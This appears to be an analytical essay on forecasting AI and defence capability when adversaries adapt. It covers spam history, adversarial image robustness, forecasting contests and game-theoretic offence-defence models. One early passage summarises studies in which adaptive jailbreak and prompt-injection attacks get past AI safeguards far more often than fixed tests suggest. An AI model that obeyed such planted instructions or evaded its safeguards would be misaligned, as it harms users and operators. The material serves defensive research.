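# Forecasting AI capability when adversaries adapt to every improvement

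## Why a better defence can leave the result unchanged

Most forecasts of AI capability extrapolate the test scores of successive systems a few years ahead. This method suits tasks like mathematics or translation, where nobody is trying to make the system fail. But spam filtering, payment fraud detection, content moderation, computer security and chatbot safeguards all face adversaries. When the system improves, these adversaries lose money or access and look for a way around it. A forecast that ignores their response can be wrong about the outcome even if it predicts the scores correctly.

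In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be solved in two years. According to CBS News' *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006*, he was counting on three remedies: a puzzle that only a human sender could solve, a computation that would be impractical for anyone mailing in bulk, and a fee that a stranger would forfeit if the recipient did not want the message. A Microsoft spokesman gave Datamation a more modest forecast, that spam would fall to "a very manageable level". The same evening, Gates said viruses would be easier to handle if the people writing them "would just do the same stuff they did last year".

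For a while, Gates's forecast looked reasonable. CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, published when the two years were up, cited figures from the email security firm MX Logic showing that spam fell from 77% of all email in 2004 to 68% in 2005. CRN still judged that the forecast had missed, partly because neither sender authentication nor payment had got very far. One analyst it interviewed thought Gates had been right, since filters had made spam manageable. But in December 2006, the New York Times article *Spam Doubles, Finding New Ways to Deliver Itself* (Stone, 2006) reported that worldwide spam volume had doubled in a year and that more than nine in ten messages were spam. The Mail & Guardian's *Spam is back with a vengeance* (2006) reported that the filtering company IronPort had counted 31 billion spam messages a day in October 2005 and 61 billion a year later.

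People still disagreed about whether Gates had been wrong. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article in Communications of the ACM, compared the forecast with the New York Times headline and concluded that Gates was right by at least one standard, because filters had kept the junk in people's inboxes tolerable. But Richi Jennings of Ferris Research told Datamation (2006) that the spam reaching inboxes had doubled in the last quarter of 2006, compared with the average of the first three, while total volume had risen by at most 20%. These periods differ from IronPort's, so the figures do not flatly contradict each other, but IronPort's show a rise in the amount sent, while Jennings's show senders mostly getting better at evading filters.

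### Three quantities

An adversarial domain is a task in which someone gains when the system fails and can change their behaviour to make it fail. Weather forecasting is not one, because a commodity trader may profit from a bad forecast but cannot change the weather. Nor is sorting mail, because people could write addresses the machine can't read, but they want their letters to arrive. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave an early list of adversarial domains, including spam and fraud detection, computer intrusion, counter-terrorism and the ranking of web pages. They observed that a system in these domains can degrade quickly after deployment, as the adversary learns to defeat it.

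Arguments about progress in these domains tend to run three quantities together.

One measure of a defence is its score on a fixed test, a benchmark whose items do not change in response to the system being tested. Examples include a collection of last year's junk mail and a file of attack texts that researchers wrote before the defence existed. The score shows how well the defence recognises attacks of a known kind and lets researchers compare two defences on equal terms.

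Another measure is performance against an adaptive attacker, who observes a defence and revises the attack against it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes adaptive from non-adaptive attackers of AI agents that browse the web. Its non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and uses one fixed page for each attack. Its adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, though not the model's internal weights, and can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. The ten-round limit is part of the result, because an attack success rate (the share of attacks that succeed) means little without the attacker's budget of attempts or computing power.

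Attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker adapts to a defence than they do in a fixed test. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested guards against jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. One guard held a fixed attack's success rate to nearly zero but failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Defences with low attack success rates on the fixed benchmark let through as many as 50% of adaptive attacks. Some of that gap comes from the choice of cases. The fixed benchmark had 420, while the adaptive attacks, which take far more resources to run, covered 40 selected as vulnerable. The result is therefore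 stronger evidence that adaptation helps attackers than of how much it helps them.

Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Adaptive Arms Race* that a defence deserves trust only after a test against an optimal adversary. Nobody can guarantee that the attacker in a test is optimal, and a more patient or inventive one might do better. The measured success rate of adaptive attacks is therefore closer to a lower bound than an upper bound.

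The remaining quantity is harm in the world, such as money stolen, hours wasted or machines compromised. It depends on how many attacks people launch, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Effective performance is what a defence achieves in use after opponents have responded, and it has to be measured in harm, losses or what the attack costs the attacker.

An example shows how the three can diverge. Suppose senders post 1 million junk messages and a filter catches 98% of them, so 20,000 arrive. If engineers raise the catch rate to 99%, only 10,000 arrive. The senders then have two ways to get 20,000 through again.

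| Situation | Junk sent | Score on last year's mail | Caught in use | Junk delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 1,000,000 | 98% | 98% | 20,000 |
| New filter, senders unchanged | 1,000,000 | 99% | 99% | 10,000 |
| New filter, senders double their volume | 2,000,000 | 99% | 99% | 20,000 |
| New filter, senders rework their messages | 1,000,000 | 99% | 98% | 20,000 |

In the last two rows, recipients receive exactly as many messages as they did at the start, although the filter's errors on the fixed test have halved. An adaptive test would pick up the reworked messages. It would miss the doubled volume, because the filter still stops 99 messages in every 100, so only a count of delivered messages would show the change. The figures from Ferris Research reflect both responses. If volume rose by a fifth and deliveries doubled, the share of messages getting past the filters must have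 risen by about two thirds.

The better filter may still have helped. If the senders would have doubled their volume anyway, the old filter would have let 40,000 messages through, and the new one spared recipients half of them. If they doubled it because of the new filter, recipients gained nothing, though the senders now pay for twice as many messages. The delivered total is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an explanation of why senders send as much as they do. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* offers an economic explanation in which better filters lead senders to send more spam.

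Senders can offset a better filter by sending more messages, but only up to a point. If the filter's catch rate rises from 98% to 99%, half as many messages get through, and senders can cancel the gain by doubling their volume. If it rises from 99% to 99.9%, they would need to send ten times as many. Whether they can do that depends on how much each message costs them, which tests of the filter don't measure.

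### What a trend line assumes

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past scores and extending it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count it among the main ways of forecasting AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. It is attractive because it rests on observed data and because similar methods have done reasonably well elsewhere, as with Moore's law for computer chips. Their examples include the "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are improving rapidly at the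 abilities that matter for AI research, and that those abilities are getting harder to measure.

The assumption that matters here is easiest to see in a formula. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks by supposing that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply the score rises with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0% and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. Fitted to the data, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues extended that line three years ahead, called the result naive, and warned that it takes no account of what drives the trend.

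Difficulty in this formula has the subscript b and no m because it is a fixed property of the test, whichever model takes it. That is right for a set of mathematics problems, since an equation does not get harder once a machine has solved it. In an adversarial domain, people who study the defence partly determine the difficulty. If they raise D by 0.55 in a year when C also rises by 0.55, the difference between the two stays the same, and so does the result in use. Even with a sound estimate of C, a forecaster therefore also needs an estimate of D.

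In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, hiding the later scores and checking how well each curve predicted them. Three of the four measures showed progress speeding up. This method is a good way to avoid choosing the wrong curve, but it doesn't account for opponents who adapt, because the hidden scores, like the visible ones, come from tests with no opponent.

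Even an accurate score on a well-made test is vulnerable to an opponent who adapts. Forecasters usually worry about a different weakness in benchmarks, in which developers train towards the test and the score overstates the system's ability. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

### Drift and response

Data can change for reasons unrelated to any opponent, which engineers call concept drift. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" flooded inboxes in April 2003 and soon faded, along with their vocabulary. The word "christmas" surged late in the year. The proportion of spam also varied, ranging from 32% to 90% of one user's daily mail within a single month. Such changes make a filter trained on old mail less accurate even if no spammer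 tries to evade it.

Fawcett treated spammers' efforts to evade filters as a separate cause of change. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) later distinguished this kind of change by three features: only the malicious items change, the change depends on which classifier the defender has deployed, and it serves to defeat that classifier. A rough way to tell adversarial change from other change is to ask whether it would have happened if the defender had used a different filter. Changes due to Christmas, for example, would have happened with any filter.

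A forecaster can measure how fast last year's filter lost accuracy to ordinary drift, allow for the seasons, and expect something similar next year. There is no such record of how adversaries will respond to a filter that nobody has deployed yet. Dalvi and colleagues noted that software that updates itself as data drift allows the source of the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier itself. Sethi and Kantardzic add that an attacker may also try to escape the monitoring meant to detect drift.

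Real cases are often harder to classify because the same message can reflect both a change of topic and an adaptation to the filter. Much of the spam of late 2006 promoted cheap shares, which looks like another passing topic, but Stone reported that these messages also lacked a feature that filters had relied on to recognise junk.

### Why defenders cannot simply be stricter

A filter that blocks everything catches 100% of spam, but it is unusable because it also blocks every legitimate message. Treating a legitimate item as malicious is called a false positive. Fawcett considers this usually far worse than letting spam through, because spam irritates the reader but a discarded message may have been important. The chief technology officer of the filtering company Brightmail, whom Fawcett cites, argued that losing even a little real mail defeats the purpose of filtering, because users must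 then read the junk folder.

In one calculation, Fawcett assumes that a false positive is ten times as bad as a missed piece of spam. At that ratio, the improvement from 98% to 99% in the example above, which keeps out 10,000 junk messages, brings no net benefit if the stricter filter also discards 1,000 legitimate ones. If it discards more than that, users would be better off with the old filter. The ratio is an assumption, and the true one varies from person to person, but a catch rate reported without a false positive rate leaves out this kind of harm.

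Defenders can tighten spam controls only so far before they block legitimate mail, as some found in 2006. Stone reported that when the network manager of the Seattle Mariners baseball team tightened the team's controls, they began blocking press notes from opposing teams. A web hosting company in Sacramento temporarily refused all mail from several countries because its servers were clogged.

Opponents can exploit this limit and others in several ways. The two responses in the table are evasion, which reworks attacks so that a larger share succeeds, and volume, which launches more of them. Displacement moves attacks from a protected target or channel to a less protected one. Imitation makes malicious items resemble legitimate ones, so that each further tightening of the defence produces more false positives. Search by repeated attempts turns a small chance of success on each try into a large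 chance over many, particularly when a failed try takes few resources and the attacker learns from it. Delayed adoption is the lag between a tool's arrival and its wide use by attackers. Spammers put pictures in their messages for years before using them in bulk to get past text filters. Princeton CITP's *Spam is Back* recalled that in the months before this bulk use, a venture capitalist had called spam a solved problem.

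## How trend forecasts have fared on adversarial tests

Gates's forecast was hard to score because he never said how little spam would count as solved. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest that was easier to score. His research group asked for predictions of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Three were ordinary tests of ability, and in the fourth an attacker tried to make the system fail.

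### Steinhardt's contest

The group recruited its forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for giving accurate probabilities. Forecasters entered a probability distribution for each question, so Steinhardt could check both how close their central estimate was and how much uncertainty they had allowed for. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years with more for the later ones. With 60 to 70 participants, that came to about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 per question.

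These were the central forecasts for June 2022 and the results:

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answering multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Naming the object in a picture that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

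The results on MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The video result was slightly above the forecast but within the range. Only the adversarial test result was below the forecast, and it was also within the range. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly.

The forecasters expected rapid progress in mathematics but still underestimated it. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and they predicted 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure surprisingly high at the time, but AI systems reached 50.3% in the first year. Small prizes may have discouraged effort, and Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Neither problem affected Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate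 forecast of MATH scores in 2026. The 2022 score of 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

### What the adversarial image test measures

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. It is an easy test for modern systems. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of ordinary and hardened image classifiers, reports a best ordinary accuracy of 99.44%.

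In the adversarial version, an attacker may alter each picture before the classifier sees it. Computers store the colours of a pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each number by at most 8. People usually notice little or no difference. The classifier gets the picture right only if it still names the original object.

Researchers write the defender's problem as

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no entry of δ larger than 8/255

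where x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is the alteration and f_θ is a classifier with adjustable parameters θ. The loss L grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and E is the average over all pictures. The inner part, max, is the attacker's best response: the permitted alteration that does most damage to this classifier on this picture. The outer part, min, is the defender's choice of parameters, knowing that the attacker will respond in this way.

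Nobody can calculate the worst alteration exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defences. One ordinary classifier on the leaderboard recognises 94.78% of unaltered pictures and 0.0% of attacked ones.

This test is partway between a fixed test and an adaptive attacker. AutoAttack works out new alterations to the pictures for each classifier, but it always uses the same four procedures, which nobody revises after studying a particular defence. RobustBench therefore has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, which accounts for any stronger attack researchers have found.

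The two columns sometimes differ a lot. One defence, which appeared in late 2021 while Steinhardt's contest was running, scored 71.28% against the standard battery and 64.20% against a stronger attack. If the first score had counted, the adversarial forecast of 70.4% would have looked slightly too low instead of too high. A later defence scored 75.28%, which would be the record today, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

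A correctly measured score on an adversarial test can still fall when somebody invents a better attack. Scores on a mathematics test can also turn out to be wrong, but because of flaws in the measurement, such as a system having seen the questions in training. Anyone fitting a trend to scores on adversarial tests should use the revised figures and expect the most recent ones to be the least reliable, because researchers have had the least time to find better attacks.

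### Where the record stands

RobustBench lists these successive records for adversarial CIFAR-10, after revision:

| Date of the defence | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The record that decided the 2022 question was set in March 2021, five months before the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to rise by almost four percentage points by June 2022, but it did not change.

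Their forecast of 70.4% for June 2022 was reasonable, if slightly low, given the trend. A straight line through the records of 2019 and March 2021 reaches the low seventies by that date. Progress stalled soon after March 2021, then resumed. The record passed 70.4% in 2023, roughly a year later than forecast, and reached 73.71% in 2024, where it remained in April 2026.

The most robust classifiers do worse on ordinary pictures. The current record holder for robustness recognises 93.68% of unaltered pictures, against 99.44% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes about eleven times as many mistakes on them. Spam filters make a similar trade-off when they block more spam but also discard real mail.

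### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the record in 2024 with *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know why such a small problem remained unsolved after a decade of work, and whether more computing power would solve it.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each training picture and then teaches the network to classify the altered version correctly. Finding the alterations makes each step of training about nine times as expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial pictures each. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the resources spent on it. For artificial pictures of perfect quality it is

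L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, E, is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources.

The formula predicted the results of training on two sets of pictures that the researchers had not used to estimate its main constants. According to the formula, earlier record holders had used networks too large for the amount of data. Using the same amount of computation as one of them, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size and scored 71.59%, up from 70.69%. With more computation, they reached 73.71%.

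Extended further, the formula implies that robust accuracy rises slowly and levels off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to running 25,000 high-end chips for 3,000 years. Their record-setting network took a little over 10^21, so gaining the remaining 16 points would take several hundred million times as much computing. This estimate also extrapolates a trend, but much further beyond the data, and it assumes present training methods. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the field needs better algorithms and network designs.

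To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They got about 64% right. If people got all of the other 7,371 right, average human accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the formula.

The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the object named in the label. For 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. An altered picture of a horse, for instance, might look like some other animal. In the rest, people could not make out any clear object. The attack had stayed within the limit of 8 on each number but still changed what these pictures showed, so it makes little sense to mark a classifier wrong for missing the original label.

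Without the invalid pictures, the network scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%, so the gap is still about 17 points. The invalid pictures explain why nobody should expect a score of 100%, but not why the best network does so much worse than people. They also don't explain the missed forecast, because the record of 66.6% was well below the highest score possible with those pictures included.

The human figures are rough because all three people belonged to the research team and the attack tailored its alterations to fool the network. Alterations designed to fool people might have lowered human accuracy further.

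### Attacking skill on fixed tasks

By contrast, forecasters have underestimated the ability of AI to attack computer systems. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, an online publication, asked its readers to forecast several AI benchmarks for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 421 people took part. Most had some experience in AI, generally five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was not inclined to underestimate AI progress in general.

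| Benchmark | Task | Score when forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

(New results during the survey raised the starting scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified.)

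The forecast for Cybench, the only one of these benchmarks that measures attacking skill, was 20 points too low. Based on the reasons some participants gave, Epoch AI suggests that some went by their impression that the problems were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others may have thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks.

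Cybench measures how well models attack software, but it is a fixed test. Its problems come from past competitions, and nobody patches the vulnerable programs when models learn to break into them. Trend extrapolation suits this kind of test, and according to Epoch AI, some of the forecasters went wrong by not using it.

METR's time horizon, the best-known trend on fixed tasks, is also growing faster. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues estimated that it doubles about every 3.6 months, down from every seven, which means it grows tenfold in a year. The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

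The rate of growth is better established than the time horizons. METR (2026) noted in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, for example, raised them by 28% to 47%.

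Progress on these tasks may also overstate progress on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these estimates by converting scores from another index, a step critics have questioned. But METR's own results also point to a gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Forecasts of performance against adversaries have to account for this gap as well as the opponent's response.

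### Does robustness lag behind capability?

Steinhardt worries that forecasters overestimate robustness and underestimate capability, and that robustness improves more slowly than capability. These two claims need separate evidence.

The evidence for a pattern in forecasters' errors is weak. The MATH result of 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google announced on 30 June 2022, the day the first round of the contest closed. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had announced Minerva a day later, the MATH result would have been almost six points below its forecast, a larger shortfall than on the adversarial test, and two tests would have finished above their forecasts and two below.

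Later forecasts were also more mixed. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own predictions for the following June, slightly overestimating the MATH score and underestimating the MMLU score. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy of a different AI forecasting tournament, on Metaculus, found no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress, although results varied with the type of question. In the AI Digest survey, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test with no attacker, was seven points too high, a larger overestimate than the one for adversarial CIFAR-10.

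There is better evidence that robustness improved slowly. The odds of success (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones) are a fairer way to compare tests than percentage points, because a ten-point gain is harder to make near the top of the scale than in the middle. In the formula Ho and colleagues use to combine benchmarks, a given gain in capability multiplies the odds on a test by the same factor wherever the score starts.

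| Test | Change in best score | Period | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% to 50.3% | August 2021 to June 2022 | 14 |
| MMLU | 49.8% to 67.5% | August 2021 to June 2022 | 2.1 |
| Cybench | 35% to 82% | About one year, to the end of 2025 | 8.5 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 66.6% to 73.7% | March 2021 to April 2026 | 1.4 |

The factors are only roughly comparable, because scores rise faster with capability on some tests than on others. Even so, scores on the adversarial test improved less in five years than scores on any of the others did in about one. The ceiling makes little difference, because counting 90% as a perfect score only raises the factor from 1.4 to 1.6.

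Slow progress could reflect a lack of effort. AI companies compete on mathematics and coding, while adversarial CIFAR-10 interests mainly researchers. Training a small language model from 2023 took about 4 × 10^22 operations, by a rule of thumb that Bartoldson and colleagues use, many times more than training their record-setting classifier. Their scaling law suggests that scaling up the same methods would achieve little, but it doesn't cover better methods, which might be found if as many people looked for them as work on language models. Results for one family of image classifiers also don't settle how the robustness of language models changes with scale.

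It is also unclear how the image test relates to real attacks. In one respect, its attacker is far more restricted than a real one, because it must start from a given picture and change each pixel value by no more than 8. A spammer can write a new message, send it from a different address or try a different victim. A classifier that resists every permitted change may still misclassify a photograph taken from an unusual angle.

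In other respects, AutoAttack has an advantage over many real attackers, because it can examine the inside of the network and loses nothing when an attempt fails. A fraudster usually has to guess how a bank's system works, and may lose a stolen card number with each failed attempt. Since some differences favour AutoAttack and others favour real attackers, a robust accuracy of 73.7% could overstate or understate how well a defence would hold up in use. Finding out which would require measuring what real attackers can change, what they know and what they risk with each attempt.

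## Models of what happens when both sides improve

A test such as AutoAttack covers one round of a contest that continues once a system is in use. The defender sees which attacks succeeded and spends more, the attacker finds a better tool, and both sides adjust again. Economists have modelled such contests for decades, mostly to study lobbying, lawsuits and wars, and security researchers have adapted their models to computer attacks. The models show which numbers matter, and they show that some plausible guesses are wrong, such as that equal progress on both sides must cancel out. They can't produce a forecast on their own, because nobody knows most of the numbers that go into them.

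### Contest success functions

A contest success function is a formula that turns the efforts of two opponents into each one's chance of winning. The most common takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study competition for political favours:

P = A/(A + D)

In a simple contest model, the attacker's chance of success is its share of the two sides' total effort, so an attacker who puts in one unit for every four of the defender's succeeds 20% of the time. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) describes a more general version that raises each side's effort to a power μ and weights it by how effective it is. When μ is close to zero and the weights are equal, the outcome is nearly a coin toss. When μ is very large, whoever makes the greater effort almost always wins.

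To find out what a better tool does, suppose that success is worth V_A to the attacker, that preventing it is worth V_D to the defender, and that a unit of effort costs them c_A and c_D. Each side adds effort until the last unit brings in only as much as it costs:

V_A × D/(A + D)² = c_A

V_D × A/(A + D)² = c_D

These are the two best responses, and the contest is in equilibrium when both hold at once. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

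(c_A × A)/(c_D × D) = V_A/V_D

The left side is the attacker's budget divided by the defender's, so the two budgets are always in the same proportion as the stakes, whatever the tools cost. *Informational Aspects of Conflict* (Wärneryd, 2010) gives the full solution. The table shows it for a break-in that would earn the attacker $100,000 and cost the defender $400,000.

| Tools | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Attacker's chance |
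|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $16,000 | $64,000 | 20% |
| Attacker's twice as good | $22,000 | $89,000 | 33% |
| Attacker's 4 times as good | $25,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| Attacker's 16 times as good | $16,000 | $64,000 | 80% |
| Both 16 times as good | $16,000 | $64,000 | 20% |

In this model, making a tool twice as good has the same effect as halving its cost, but not every improvement works this way. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) note in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* that some economists model a stronger contestant by changing the power μ for that side alone, in which case the size of the advantage depends on how much effort each side is already making.

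A forecaster who assumed that both budgets would stay at their old levels would get the attacker's chance right in every row but often get the spending wrong. Spending is a poor guide to who is winning, because each side spends the same amount in the first and fourth rows even though the attacker's chance rises from 20% to 80%. Budgets peak when the two sides are evenly matched. After that, the attacker doesn't need to spend as much, and the defender gets less for each extra dollar.

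In the last row, equal progress cancels out completely because the Tullock formula depends on the ratio of the two efforts, which stays the same when both double. Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that success might depend on the difference instead. If the attacker makes one unit of effort and the defender two, the ratio formula gives the attacker a 33% chance, both before and after the two sides double their effort. One formula based on the difference gives 27% before and 12% after. Whether equal progress is neutral or helps the side already ahead therefore depends on which formula modellers choose, often for convenience.

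The outcome also depends on whether one side moves first. In the table, both sides choose their budgets at the same time, but Wärneryd also analyses the case where one side commits first and the other can see its choice. With equal tools, the defender in this example could openly spend $100,000, and the attacker would do best to stay away. That is better for the defender than spending $64,000 and losing one time in five. If the attacker's tool becomes twice as good, deterrence costs $200,000, and if it becomes four times as good, moving first no longer helps. A small improvement in the attacker's tool can therefore matter a great deal if it makes deterrence too expensive. But deterrence works only if attackers can see the defence, and Wärneryd cites a result that even slight doubt about what they have seen can remove the advantage of moving first.

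### Why growth may help attackers first

A computer system has many weak points, and an attacker may need only one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask how this affects a contest in which both sides keep investing more. They argue that the offence-defence balance changes with the amount invested, whereas earlier writers had often treated it as a constant, such as three dollars of attack for every dollar of defence. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an attacker can walk round it, but a wall twice as long may stop an army.

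Their model of software concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If a system has N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the attacker can expect to hold

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

zero-days. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. The two sides search independently, and the defender fixes everything it finds. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds any given one with probability p, the attacker holds 100p(1 − p).

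At p = 0.1, the attacker finds ten flaws and the defender has already fixed one of them, which leaves nine. At p = 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and the defender has fixed 25 of them, which leaves 25. At p = 0.9, the attacker finds 90 and the defender has fixed 81 of them, which leaves nine. Better tools on both sides help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

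The later decline in zero-days happens only if defenders use the better tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that are slow to modernise, objects that the result assumes companies will invest in defence. If attackers find 90% of the flaws while a slow company still finds only 10%, the attackers hold 81 zero-days, far more than at any point when the two sides improve together.

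Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce the pattern. A defender who fully covers a weak point must be safe there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every weak point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Finally, the attack as a whole must succeed if, and only if, it succeeds at one or more points.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Destroying one missile doesn't block the path of the next, and a ship can launch only so many interceptors before they hit each other. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping its target, then on average three missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and 30 get through when 100 face 100. More investment on both sides always helps the attacker. Spam filtering looks more like missile defence than software repair, because catching one message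 doesn't stop the next.

Software has a limited number of flaws, but nobody knows how many. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them ...".

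The Firefox numbers also fit an early stage of the process, when a better tool finds many flaws that the last one missed. If both models searched the same code, the earlier one found at most 22 of 293 flaws, or 7.5%. The newer one may have found nearly all of the remaining flaws or only a small part of them. Searching again with a different tool would help settle this. If the two searches are independent, the share of one tool's flaws that the other also found is an estimate of p.

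Older evidence of this kind suggested a low p. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart, the most thorough at the time, supported this claim but did not prove it. If the claim was true at the time, better tools on both sides would have helped attackers at first. But both studies predate AI that can search code well.

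Several changes to the model shift the turning point. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, the attacker holds fewer zero-days. With a correlation of 0.4 between their finds, the peak falls from 25 to 15. AI may increase this overlap, particularly if attackers and defenders use the same models. New code has the opposite effect because it brings new flaws. A defender who finds 90% of the flaws in this year's software still falls behind if programmers add new ones faster than the defender can find them.

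In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a later article on the same work, Garfinkel and Dafoe warn that people often fail to foresee changes in the balance between offence and defence. Before the First World War, most analysts missed how much machine guns and barbed wire had helped the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a new capability is harder to analyse than more of an existing one, such as faster searches for flaws, because both sides have to work out new tactics by trial and error.

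### Holes that defenders can only watch

The model assumes that a defender who finds a hole can close it. The economist Tom Cunningham distinguishes between holes that defenders can plug and holes that they can only watch. A programmer can repair a faulty line of code, but a bank can't stop its customers from believing a convincing caller. The bank has to watch for suspicious payments instead, and it has a limited number of people to check them.

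The difference can reverse the result. Suppose the defender can't fix any of the 100 holes and has only enough staff to watch 20. The attacker can use any of the other 80.

| Share of holes each side finds | Usable holes if the defender plugs all it finds | Usable holes if the defender can watch only 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 72 |

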